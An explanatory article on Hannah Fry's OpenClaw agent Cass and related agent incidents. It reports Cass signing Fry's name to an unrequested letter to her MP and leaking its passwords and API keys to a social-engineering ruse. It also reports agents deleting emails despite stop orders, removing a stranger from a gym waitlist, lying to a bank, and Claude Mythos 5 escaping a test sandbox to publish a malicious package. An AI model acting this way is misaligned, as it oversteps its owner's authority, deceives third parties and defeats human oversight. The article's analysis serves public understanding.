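# Hannah Fry's AI agent Cass: the mug shop, the shutdown threat and the leaked passwords

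## Who built Cass, how it worked and what record exists

Cass was an AI agent that the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built in spring 2026 to see what happens when software has real accounts and a bank card. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as email, a browser or a payment card, until a task ends. The language model, a program trained on text to produce the next piece of any text it is given, chooses each step. Fry presented the results in a YouTube video in early May 2026. In November the journalist Stephen Owens retold them for employers in *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

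The experiment produced four episodes. Fry and Maginnis told Cass to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. It filed a complaint and also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's real name. They asked it for 50 paperclips, and it ran up more than $100 in usage costs without getting past the CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep programs out. It designed a mug and opened an online shop. When the team threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m., it sent many emails and posts, but it sold nothing. Fry also posed as a software engineer called George and got Cass to reveal its passwords and its API keys, the secret codes that let a program use an online service at the key owner's expense. Getting secrets by deceiving whoever holds them is called social engineering.

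### The people and the set-up

Fry is the University of Cambridge's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics, and she also makes television. Her three-part BBC Two series *AI Confidential* began on 23 February 2026, a little over two months before the Cass video. In *'I don’t think it’s that weird'*, a BBC Science Focus interview about the series, she described people as "right on the brink" of having their own agents, such as one that picks a holiday, checks the diary and the budget, talks to travel agents and books. She worried that an agent dealing with a company's agent might not act in its owner's interest and, as an extreme case, imagined someone's agent shutting down the power to Spain. She added that the companies know about the risk and try to design around it. Fry therefore already had a view of what might go wrong when she came to Cass, which matters because she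 presents the film herself.

Maginnis is the founder and chief executive of the company Sourcery AI. At least one other engineer, whom Owens does not name, worked on the project. Danny Denhard and Jonathan Wagstaffe, who discussed the video on their podcast for business leaders, emphasise this expertise in *Dr Hannah Fry's AI Agent Experiment* and treat the case as a reminder that agents fail even when developers build them. That is a fair point, since nobody can blame Cass's failures on an amateur's mistakes. But the builders set Cass up to find out what an agent does with a lot of freedom, so it is poor evidence of how an agent behaves after a cautious company has configured it.

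They gave the agent email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. They talked to it in a WhatsApp group and let it name itself. It chose Cassandra, whom it called "the one who always knew the truth, even when nobody listened." In Greek myth, Apollo gives Cassandra the gift of prophecy, then curses her so that no one will believe her. Fry said anyone who knows the story would find the choice either funny or worrying.

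A more ordinary explanation is that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing will readily produce a name with a story attached when asked for one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made much the same point about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where early in 2026 the agents wrote to one another about whether they were conscious. He thought they were playing out science fiction from their training data, and called most of what they wrote "complete slop".

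### How an agent works

A language model on its own can only reply with text. It cannot open a web page, press a button or spend money. ChatGPT runs on such a model, and *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (Asghar, 2026) lists Claude, Gemini and Llama among the alternatives. The developers of all four have models that can drive an agent. Ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent. For Cass, that software was OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger.

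OpenClaw runs on the owner's own computer or on a rented one. Its central program, the gateway, connects the language model to chat apps, a browser, email and files. A viewer's summary of Fry's video in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos* divides the agent's loop into three steps: look, ask and act. The software takes a screenshot or reads some text, sends it to the model and asks what to do next. It then carries out the model's answer, which may mean a keystroke, a click or an email. It looks at the result and repeats the loop until the task is finished, dozens of times a minute according to the same summary.

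Much of what happened to Cass depended on the middle move. The context is all the text that goes to the model for one decision, including instructions and earlier messages. The model carries nothing over from one decision to the next, so at the fortieth step it has only the information about the task that the software put into the context for that step. The software is free, but companies that host models charge for this text by the token, a unit of roughly a short word or part of one. *Agents Unleashed*, a guide to OpenClaw from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that these companies may bill for the tokens going in as well as those coming out.

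For example, Deni Ellis Béchard, then a technology writer at Scientific American, set up another agent in January 2026 for the magazine's article *OpenClaw*. The software prompted him for a name, a personality and a "vibe", and he chose Cy, "AI assistant" and "sharp and efficient". He selected Claude as the model and connected the agent to WhatsApp and Telegram. When he later forwarded Cy some voice memos to transcribe, the agent downloaded and installed transcription software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then transcribed the memos and saved the text in a document on his desktop.

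Béchard gives only the result of each stage, but the rounds in between are easy enough to reconstruct from the tools that Willison's own OpenClaw agent listed at his request. These included searching the web, fetching a page, controlling a browser, running a command on the computer, and reading, writing or editing a file. At the start, the context would hold the agent's standing instructions, some notes about Béchard, the list of tools, and the new message with its recordings. The model would output a request for a tool, such as a web search for transcription programs, and OpenClaw would run the search and add the results to the context. The model's next output would be a command to download and install one of those programs. OpenClaw would run that too and add the resulting success message or error to the context. Another round would run the new program on the recordings, and another would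 write the text to a file. The loop would stop when the model produced a message to the owner instead of a tool request.

Béchard had given Cy a goal without telling it which program to use, or that it would need one. If the installation had failed, the error message would have been added to the context, and the model would probably have responded with a different command. Much of the persistence that people notice in agents comes from this loop, which continues after a failure. After the memos, Béchard told Cy to install whatever it needed to make phone calls and to ring him when it was ready, and his phone rang as he was finishing the article.

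Two further parts of the design matter for Cass. One is memory. OpenClaw keeps notes between sessions in plain text files, and DeepLearning.AI's guide lists the default set:

- USER.md holds information about the owner.
- IDENTITY.md holds information about the agent.
- SOUL.md holds the rules for its behaviour.
- TOOLS.md describes the tools it has.
- HEARTBEAT.md sets out when and how it should connect to different applications.

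Both the owner and the agent can edit these files. Nobody has described Cass's files, but if its builders kept the usual arrangement, the memory they threatened to erase was a folder of documents like these.

The other part is how messages arrive. Owners give orders through the chat apps they already use, so running an agent feels like texting an assistant. An agent can also start work without a new order, either on a schedule or in response to an event. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), a post by the community manager of the OpenClaw Foundation, describes an agent that watches a parent's inbox for emails from school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due or there is an activity to prepare for. That agent uses one inbox and reports to one place, whereas Cass had an inbox, several public accounts, a bank card and a group chat. In the group chat, a message from Maginnis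 and a message from someone he had just introduced would both reach the model as text in its context.

### Where OpenClaw came from

Steinberger, who had earlier founded a document-software company, published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, from "WhatsApp Relay". By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and on 27 January Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot, because its mascot was a lobster and lobsters molt to grow. He did not like that name, and three days later he changed it to OpenClaw.

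The project also became famous during this time. Willison, writing when it was two months old, reported over 114,000 stars on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. By 2 March it had 247,000. Stars measure attention better than use, but DeepLearning.AI's guide also reports two million visitors within a few days, millions of installations, and hobbyists rushing to buy Mac Mini computers so that their agents could have a separate machine. Users had their agents open more than a million accounts on Moltbook in about a week. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the software. By 8 March Krebs on Security (2026), a site that covers computer crime, described such agents as increasingly popular with developers and IT workers. Security researchers had objected from the start, and in March the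 Chinese government moved to keep OpenClaw out of state agencies and banks.

When Fry and Maginnis started using OpenClaw, it was famous, at most five months old and changing almost daily. Rudolph counts 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 began to delay them. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 with a simpler installation and a rebuilt browser app. It had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. Cass ran on a version at least three months older, so what its builders experienced in the spring reflects OpenClaw as it was then, and some of the details will be out of date.

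OpenClaw is still active, though it is now one of several personal agents. On 9 September Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, announced the backing of Red Hat, a large company that sells open-source software to businesses. The notes for an October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), include full backups and updates to chat and automations. In January people had marvelled that an agent could make a phone call. In November Loosemore (2026), in *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis*, tested whether personal agents would use a government change-of-address service built for them. He tried OpenClaw, Meta's Muse, Claude's Duet and a product called Instinct.

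### What the record consists of

The primary record is Fry's video, which runs for about twenty minutes. It came out in May 2026, according to the blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent*, dated 29 May 2026. Durham University recommended the video to staff and students who kept asking in workshops what AI agents are, and it seems to have been many people's introduction to the subject.

Owens's article appeared on 9 November in the magazine's American edition. The New Zealand edition published it the next day under a different headline, *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026). The two texts differ in small ways (a "new hire" in one is a "new starter" in the other) and count as a single account. The phrase "to save itself", which appears in both headlines, is an interpretation of what the agent did. By then the video was six months old,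 and the software Cass ran on had since gone through its largest update.

The other written accounts come from viewers: the Postscript, the podcast notes by Denhard and Wagstaffe, and *A Study On LLM Agents and What They Can Do*, a discussion among users of the Godot game engine. They agree with Owens on the main events. Because they all relied on the same twenty-minute video, their agreement is good evidence of what it contains but not that it gives a full picture of the experiment.

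The accounts also disagree on some details. Owens says the experiment lasted "about two weeks", while the Postscript has "several weeks". Owens is the better source on this, as a reporter who gives a specific figure. The Postscript is plainly a rough summary, and it wrongly places Fry at Oxford. The paperclip hunt cost more than $100 according to Owens, roughly $100 according to Denhard and Wagstaffe, and £100 according to the opening post on the Godot forum. None of these differences affects the main story, but they are a reason not to rely on any detail that only one viewer recorded.

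A larger difficulty is that Fry and her colleagues chose what to show. The video condenses two weeks into 20 minutes, and some of that time goes to a philosopher discussing what happens when everyone can have a thousand times more done on their behalf, and to the story of a director at Meta whose agent deleted 200 emails and ignored her commands to stop. A film-maker would naturally keep the letter to the MP and drop an afternoon when the agent did as it was told, and that isn't dishonest. But nobody can work out from the video how often Cass went wrong, because the four memorable episodes might come from five tasks or two hundred.

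No one who wrote about the video mentions a comparison run. Finding out what the shutdown threat did would take a second agent with the same shop and the same evening but no threat, and preferably twenty of each, because a language model can give different answers to the same context. Fry and Maginnis had one agent and one attempt. Fry says in the video, "I still don't quite know what to make of what happened next."

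It is also unclear which language model chose Cass's steps. Owens, Denhard and Wagstaffe, and the forum's users do not name it, and the Postscript mentions "GPT or Gemini" only as examples of what an agent might consult. The model can't be inferred from the software either, because OpenClaw in early 2026 offered Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as defaults and also worked with models from Google, OpenAI, Moonshot and others. This is a serious gap because the model makes the decisions, and models differ. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI gave six models the same hopeless task of recovering a £350 train fare after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* that Grok 4.7 spammed an MP's office 50 times, while Gemini lied to a bank. Comparing six models on one task makes it possible to begin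 separating a particular model's habits from the effects of the situation. Cass's case doesn't allow that comparison, because it involves only one model, which is unidentified.

The most useful missing record is a full log of what went into Cass's context and what came out. Willison raised the problem in February over a different case, in which an account that seemed to run on OpenClaw published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software library. Willison thought it looked like something an agent might do unprompted, but he also pointed out that an owner could easily prompt an agent to do it while staying in full control. No one has accused Fry or Maginnis of staging anything. But how far Cass acted on its own depends on exactly what they typed into the WhatsApp group, and the written accounts include only fragments of that.

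## The pothole complaint and the letter signed with Fry's name

Reporting a pothole in Greenwich was one of Cass's early tasks and at first seemed to be one of its successes. According to Human Resources Director, Cass found an email address for complaints and filed a report, then wrote to Fry's MP in her name. A viewer's summary in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos* says this took seconds. Denhard and Wagstaffe add that Fry had not explicitly allowed Cass to use her name.

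An MP was an odd person to write to, because councils look after most local roads in England and an MP's office can do little about a pothole except pass the complaint on. *New report* (2025), by mySociety, covers 5,400 messages sent through WriteToThem, the charity's website for people in Britain to contact their representatives. Most messages to MPs were for campaigning about policy, while requests for help with an individual problem were more common in messages to councillors. A resident who wanted to press the matter would more naturally have tried a councillor, and would probably have given the council a few days first.

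Cass did more than Fry had asked when it wrote to the MP, and it signed the letter as Fry. These are separate problems. If it had signed as "Cass, an AI agent working for Hannah Fry", it would still have exceeded the task, but without misleading anyone. Cass could also have complained only to the council, as asked, but signed Fry's name to words she hadn't written. The two problems need different remedies, because a rule about how an agent signs its letters doesn't limit how many it sends.

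### Doing more than the owner asked

An instruction to report a pothole leaves a lot out, including how many people to tell and when to stop. A human assistant fills such gaps by guessing what the boss would mind. An agent's model has to infer this too, and OpenClaw's design favours action. Krebs on Security describes the software as built to take the initiative, using information about its owner's life and wishes. By that standard, the letter to the MP was hardly a malfunction. Fry presumably wanted the road mended, and plenty of owners would have been pleased with the letter. But Cass did not ask her before sending the email, which could not then be taken back.

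An agent told to ask before acting may still act without permission. Fry's video tells the story of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, who gave her OpenClaw agent access to her main email inbox in February 2026. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her instruction, which was to suggest what it would archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue ordered it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to the Mac mini where it was working.

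She attributes this to the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. When the context approaches that limit, the software replaces the older part with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The shortened version left out the instruction to wait, so the model chose its later steps without it.

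That is Yue's own diagnosis, and she was not certain of it. She had already deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she found in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* accordingly treats the whole episode as her report. If she is right, "ask me first" is a weak safeguard when it is only one sentence among thousands. The agent later apologised and wrote that "it won't happen again", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. A model that carries nothing over between decisions can act on that promise only if the software saves it and puts it back into the context.

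Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Fortune (2026) concluded that if someone in her job can lose control of an agent, others will too. Yet her approach looked sensible. She tested the agent on something small, found that it worked, and then gave it the real task. The small test could not reveal a fault that appears only when there is too much text.

The Australian case did more harm to an outsider. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man it called Andrew was tired of booking his morning gym classes and had an OpenClaw agent do it. The agent bypassed the booking system's limits and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym permitted. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew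 up to third. The agent told him what it had done, but when he asked it to put the other customer back, it said it could not.

The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, responded with a public statement (ASD, 2026). It classed the incident as "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person approve their actions, especially those that affect other people.

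Andrew's second request was partly to blame. Nobody moves up a waiting list unless someone ahead drops out, so the only fair answer was no. An agent that keeps trying until something works is badly suited to a task it should abandon. The same persistence can be valuable elsewhere. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) sets the gym case beside Claude's work on a 167-year-old mathematical problem, on which the model made a major advance after 650 failed ideas. Failed ideas in mathematics use up only computing time, but the gym agent was experimenting with a stranger's booking.

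The story warrants caution. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* found considerable public scepticism for that reason. ASD's statement repeats what ABC reported and mentions no investigation of its own. Andrew was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude, but Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, pointed out that nobody had specified the exact model. He told the magazine that the latest models from the leading laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and "usually" still allows for exceptions.

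Like Fry's video, the two cases don't show how often agents overreach, but they show that Cass's letter had more than one possible cause. Yue's agent apparently lost a rule it had been given, while Andrew's had a request it could satisfy only by disadvantaging someone else. Nobody reports that Cass had any rule about asking first, so its behavior is probably the easiest of the three to explain.

### Writing as someone else

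An agent can take on its owner's identity by using the owner's accounts or, less often, by signing the owner's name. Krebs on Security notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, so owners log it in to their email and chat apps or give it the passwords and keys. The email service then receives the same proof of identity whether the owner or the agent sends the message. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to the contacts of Chris Boyd, a software engineer who had connected it to his iMessage account. His contacts would have seen the messages arrive from Boyd.

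Signing an email with someone's name does not require access to that person's email account, because a signature is just text at the end of the message. Written reports on Fry's video do not make clear which address the letter to the MP came from. If Cass used its own address, the header gave the MP's staff a small clue that Fry had not sent the letter herself, but the signature contradicted it.

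Cass probably signed the letter with Fry's name because it was following the pattern of letters to MPs in its training text. By convention MPs take up cases only for their own constituents, and their offices ask for a name and address, so these letters end with a constituent's name. A letter from "Cass" would have had little chance of a reply. The model needn't have malfunctioned to follow this pattern. When promoting its mugs, however, Cass told a newspaper's technology editor that it was an AI, so whether it disclosed this seems to have depended on what suited the task.

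The MP's office had little chance of noticing. In The House's *I use AI as an MP*, the member for Northampton South reports receiving more than 500 emails a week, from template campaigns to complex legal problems. A polite letter about a real pothole, with a real constituent's name on it, gives a caseworker no reason to ring up and check. In older office practice, a secretary who signs for an absent employer writes "p.p." beside the name to show that someone else signed, but email has no equivalent that an agent must use.

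A separate identity for the agent would supply one. In IBTimes UK's *Paola Estefania de Campos De Franco Says AI Agents Should Be Hired* (2026), the creator of the Agent Auth Protocol, a scheme for identifying agents, argues that each agent should have its own identity, limited authority, a record of its actions and an off switch. She is promoting her own protocol, but it draws on a distinction older than AI agents. Security engineers distinguish impersonation, where a program presents its user's credentials and looks exactly like the user, from delegation, where its credentials name both the program and the person it acts for.

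With delegation, Cass's letter might have arrived with a verifiable statement that it came from Cass, acting for Hannah Fry, who had authorised it to report road defects to Greenwich council. The MP's staff could then have seen that the letter fell outside that authority, or the email system could have refused to send it. Fry could have looked up what Cass had sent in her name. To stop it, she could have cancelled Cass's credentials and kept her own passwords. Giving an agent its own limited credentials also reduces what an intruder can steal. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of badly configured OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet, and anyone who broke into one could impersonate the owner to the owner's contacts.

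The scheme has two weaknesses. It works only if the recipient's system checks the credentials, and an MP's inbox accepts email from anyone. It also doesn't control what the message says. An agent with its own valid identity can still sign an email "Yours sincerely, Hannah Fry", and Cass did so if it wrote from its own address. Separate identities would therefore need a rule about signatures and software to enforce it.

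In the meantime, courts have to decide who is legally responsible for such a message. Under the common law of agency, an agent's act binds the principal, the person the agent acts for, mainly when the agent has actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever that job ordinarily requires. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own conduct has led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A principal can also ratify an act by adopting it afterwards. The council complaint was plainly within Cass's authority under these tests. The letter to the MP is arguable, because Cass's builders had told it to report one pothole but had also given it accounts and freedom to decide how to act.

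But Cass cannot be an agent in that legal sense, since a program is not a legal person. Courts can more simply treat its output as coming from whoever runs it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Denhard and Wagstaffe agree that whoever runs an agent is accountable for it: "Right now it is you!" This is harsher than the rule for employers of human assistants, who can sometimes show that the assistant had no authority.

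A letter about a pothole creates no contract, so the question mattered very little here. If Cass had invented an injury or accused a council officer of negligence, Fry would have had to disown a letter that her own software had sent in her name. She is also well known, and an MP's office might reasonably give her letter more attention than most, so Cass was using her reputation as well as her money.

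### When complaining takes no effort

The philosopher in Fry's video worries about what will happen when everyone has an agent to send such letters, though one extra letter to one MP is a trivial burden. In the Postscript's version of the argument, society relies on "scarce agency", meaning people's limited time and attention, and ticket queues, legal enforcement and markets could break down without that limit. The Postscript misspells the philosopher's name as "Nicholas Lmblad". He is almost certainly Nicklas Lundblad, because the author of the newsletter Unpredictable Patterns, who signs as "Nicklas", makes the same argument at greater length.

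Unpredictable Patterns' *The token race* argues that institutions assume attention is scarce, which nobody had to write down because it had always been true. A queue for concert tickets works because only some people will give up the time to stand in it. If a million agents can queue, the tickets go more or less at random. Academic journals rely on papers being harder to write than to review, and they struggle once that reverses. Both sides then race to use more AI. English councils, for example, are trying out AI tools for planning decisions partly because residents now use AI to write objections, and residents may respond with more AI. This artificial attention uses tokens, so the side that can buy more of them has the advantage, and both may spend heavily for no better result.

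In this argument, the effort of writing a complaint limits the number of complaints to what an office can handle. It also gives officials evidence of how strongly people feel, because someone who spends an evening on a letter presumably cares. If complaints take little effort, either benefit could be lost. A council could in principle hire staff to handle the extra complaints, but the evidence of strong feeling would be harder to recover. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that where officials use the number of submissions to measure strength of feeling, AI will increasingly make that measure less reliable.

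There is good evidence that easier reporting brings more reports, some of it unrelated to AI. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2016 that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services. The case is close to Cass's because such apps are meant for reporting problems like street defects. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) cite the finding in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, the broadest attempt so far to find out whether AI is having a similar effect. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Their definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search.

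The researchers scanned 13 areas of government in 12 countries, using language models to search and people to check the results. They began with 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. The 84 cases that passed came from 11 of the countries, and officials pointed to AI in 58 of them. In Germany, for instance, some social courts attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI.

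This supports the philosopher's premise better than the prediction of collapse. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show how much of any increase AI caused. Officials' attributions are also limited evidence, because an overstretched office may find AI a convenient explanation. The researchers plotted requests over time for 12 services, and only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In almost every case, people used a language model to write the text and then submitted it themselves. They found no evidence yet of widespread use of agents that navigate government websites alone. Cass looked up the address and sent the complaint unaided, a kind of use that had barely begun.

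British evidence is also uneven. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports that one AI-driven campaign generated at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. But the same article gives more modest annual increases in freedom of information requests, of 6% at Telford and Wrekin and 7% at Merton. The complexity of requests may be a larger burden than their volume. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026), from the ICO, the information rights regulator, describes requests that misquote legislation or need substantial clarification before staff can process them. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, found a recent upsurge in complaints to the UK's main complaints services, but he cautions that direct evidence of AI's role is limited.

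MPs' casework was growing long before AI agents could write to them. Lilly reports in *Casework Crisis* that nearly two decades ago, the body that reviewed MPs' pay worried that casework "appears to be growing inexorably". Offices then handled a few hundred letters a week, and some MPs now publish figures that imply tens of thousands of cases a year. Charities' template campaigns had already meant that writing to an MP took almost no effort. The scarcity the philosopher describes has therefore been declining for some time, and MPs have coped, well or badly, without their offices collapsing.

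False identities are a more distinct danger. Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* describes the chief executive of a property company who pleaded guilty to using AI to create planning objections from invented neighbours to the London nightclub Heaven. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay £85 plus a small surcharge. Fry is real and did want the pothole reported, but a caseworker reading either letter would have no easy way to tell whether the named person existed, let alone whether that person had read it.

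The case for making access easier is that effort is a poor filter for need. It favours people with free evenings and confidence in writing to officials, and it stops many who have a good claim. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate these obstacles, or even maintain them deliberately, because they hold down the number of people who claim. Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government Ombudsman, told Peters that AI can help people "who might otherwise struggle to put their concerns into words". The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* goes much further and describes a possible future in which agents help people escape conflicts where one side's gain is the other's loss, though this is only a hope at this stage.

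mySociety offers the most useful way to decide between these views, because it asks who benefits when a request succeeds. A planning dispute has a winner and a loser, so cheaper objections mostly raise the cost for both sides. A pothole report helps everyone who uses the road. Once the council has mended the hole, nobody else needs to complain about it, and a public site such as mySociety's FixMyStreet can show that someone has already reported it. On this view Cass's complaint to Greenwich was just the kind of message that agents should make easier. Its letter to the MP added a second office's work to the same pothole and gave the council no new information.

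The quickest ways to reduce demand would hinder both messages. Schmitz and colleagues list fees, limits on the number of requests and requirements to appear in person, and warn that these often make access less equal. The philosopher makes the same criticism of requiring residents to object to a planning application in person, since only people with time to spare could do it. More staff or better-designed services would avoid that unfairness, but they take longer. Councils are considering smaller steps, including word limits and asking residents to explain a problem aloud.

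Schmitz and colleagues also recommend building digital identity checks into the services most exposed to flooding. Such a check could have caught the nightclub's imaginary neighbours. But if Fry had given Cass her login, Cass would have passed, because the account belonged to a real resident of the right constituency. To learn whether Fry knew about the letter, the MP's office would still have needed a record of what she had authorised Cass to do.

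## Fifty paperclips: over $100 spent and nothing bought

Fry and Maginnis also asked Cass to buy 50 paperclips. Success was easier to judge than with the pothole, because Cass would either buy the paperclips or not. Cass found a bargain that, according to Denhard and Wagstaffe, would have saved 50p, but it couldn't get past anti-bot checks. It kept trying and ran up more than $100 in what Human Resources Director calls "AI usage costs".

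The $100 went on tokens, paid to the company that hosted the language model. Cass also had a payment card, but no order went through, so no shop charged it. Each time the software called the model for the next step, it cost Cass's owners a little, and even a strict limit on the card would not have reduced that spending.

### How the bill grew

*A Postscript about Claude Mythos* attributes the cost to the software re-sending the entire chat history for every decision. No other account records this detail, but it is easy to believe because agents ordinarily work this way. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models fixing bugs in real software, and these agents also carried the full history unchanged into every new round.

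The arithmetic is simple. Let *s* be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the context, such as the standing instructions and the list of tools. Let *k* be the number that each step adds, which covers the model's request and whatever came back, perhaps a web page or an error message. The first call sends *s* + *k* tokens, the second sends *s* + 2*k*, and so on. Over *n* calls the total is:

total tokens sent = *s·n* + *k·n*(*n* + 1)/2

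The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second contains *n* squared, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples it. If Cass's first web search returned 2,000 tokens of results, its owners paid for those tokens again with every later call, including those made while Cass was stuck on a CAPTCHA.

In an example with invented figures, each step sends a fixed 10,000 tokens plus a history that grows by 2,000 tokens a step, at $3 per million tokens sent. A run of 100 steps sends 11.1 million tokens and costs about $33. A run of 200 steps sends 42.2 million and costs about $127. The bill passes $100 at step 178. If the loop really ran dozens of times a minute, according to the Postscript, it would reach that step in less than ten minutes.

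None of the accounts gives the number of steps Cass took or the price its builders paid, so the example can't reconstruct the real bill. It also leaves out the text the model wrote, which costs more per token than the text it receives. But it shows that an agent can run up a three-figure bill without buying anything or malfunctioning. Prices differ between models and change often, so repeating the calculation requires the current price. The total is proportional to that price, so the 200 steps would cost $42 at $1 per million tokens and $422 at $10.

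Owners can reduce the cost by using caching, which many hosting companies offer. The company saves the results of processing a piece of text and charges much less when the same text is sent again. Owners can also use software that shortens the history. The table applies both methods to the example, assuming that cached text costs a tenth of the usual price and ignoring any storage fee.

| Arrangement | 100 steps | 200 steps |
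|---|---|---|
| Whole history at full price | $33 | $127 |
| Whole history, cached | $4 | $14 |
| History kept below 50,000 tokens, no caching | at most $15 | at most $30 |

Caching makes the run far cheaper, but doubling the steps still more than triples the cost. Bai and colleagues found something similar in practice when they broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cached text was the cheapest kind per token, but there was so much of it that it made up the largest part of the bill at every stage of the work.

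Shortening the history limits the size of each call, which changes the shape of the curve. It also removes information, and in Summer Yue's inbox that apparently included the instruction to wait for her approval. The host then has to process the rewritten history afresh, which loses some of the saving from caching.

A $10 spending cap would have ended the uncached example after 52 steps, and it would still limit spending if every other assumption in the example were wrong. However, a cap doesn't make the agent more efficient, and it may stop a run that was one step from success.

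That matters because the cost of a particular run is hard to predict. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting an agent's consumption while it works, points out that the retained context can be billed again with each new request, so the remaining cost depends on both the number and the length of the calls left. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt each problem four times. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the gap reached thirtyfold. If Fry had sent Cass out for the same paperclips the next day, the bill might easily have been half or twice as large.

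### Why the checks stopped it

A CAPTCHA is meant to block automated shoppers like Cass. Without one, programs can open fake accounts, copy a site's contents or abuse its promotions in bulk, and a shop can't easily tell those programs from one that is only trying to buy 50 paperclips. Sites may show the test only when a visitor's traffic looks automated.

Most leading AI models can now read a CAPTCHA's distorted letters, but some other puzzles remain difficult. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA, with each model working as an agent that saw the page, acted and saw the result. Four of the five leading models transcribed text perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, at 90%, but scored only about 56% on a puzzle that requires clicking icons in the right order. Adding clutter to the page lowered its overall score to 79%.

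The largest drop came when the researchers repeated the test on eight of the ten kinds of puzzle and checked whether the agent's actions, as well as its final answer, were consistent with someone actually solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%. The best score was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Song and colleagues traced weaker models' failures to misreading the picture. Middling models often picked the right target but clicked or dragged in slightly the wrong place, and the strongest tended to lose track of a puzzle that changed as they worked on it. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, describes inaccurate clicking in a study from Bern University of Applied Sciences. Asked to click the one ring with a gap, a model correctly described a cyan ring in the lower central part of the screen but could not give coordinates accurate enough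 to hit it.

These models date from about the time of Cass, so their results make its failure unsurprising. Nobody has said which kind of check Cass encountered. Failed attempts were also expensive, because each one added text or a screenshot to the history, and every later call sent the whole history again.

The position was less clear by September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and needed an account to do so.

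Registration held the model up for most of the session. According to Anthropic's timeline, it settled on the plan before its 70th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reports that the published transcript runs to 1,022 pages and that the CAPTCHA stumped the model. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of the model going over the same pictures to find the odd shape out and doubting each conclusion until the puzzle expired and it had to start again. At one point the model suggested that the test might be "broken by design".

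The model did eventually get its account, so the barrier only delayed it. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of such tests. That doesn't show it could get past a shop's defences, which may also examine how a visitor behaves. Still, a shop would be unwise to assume that what stopped Cass in the spring will stop later agents.

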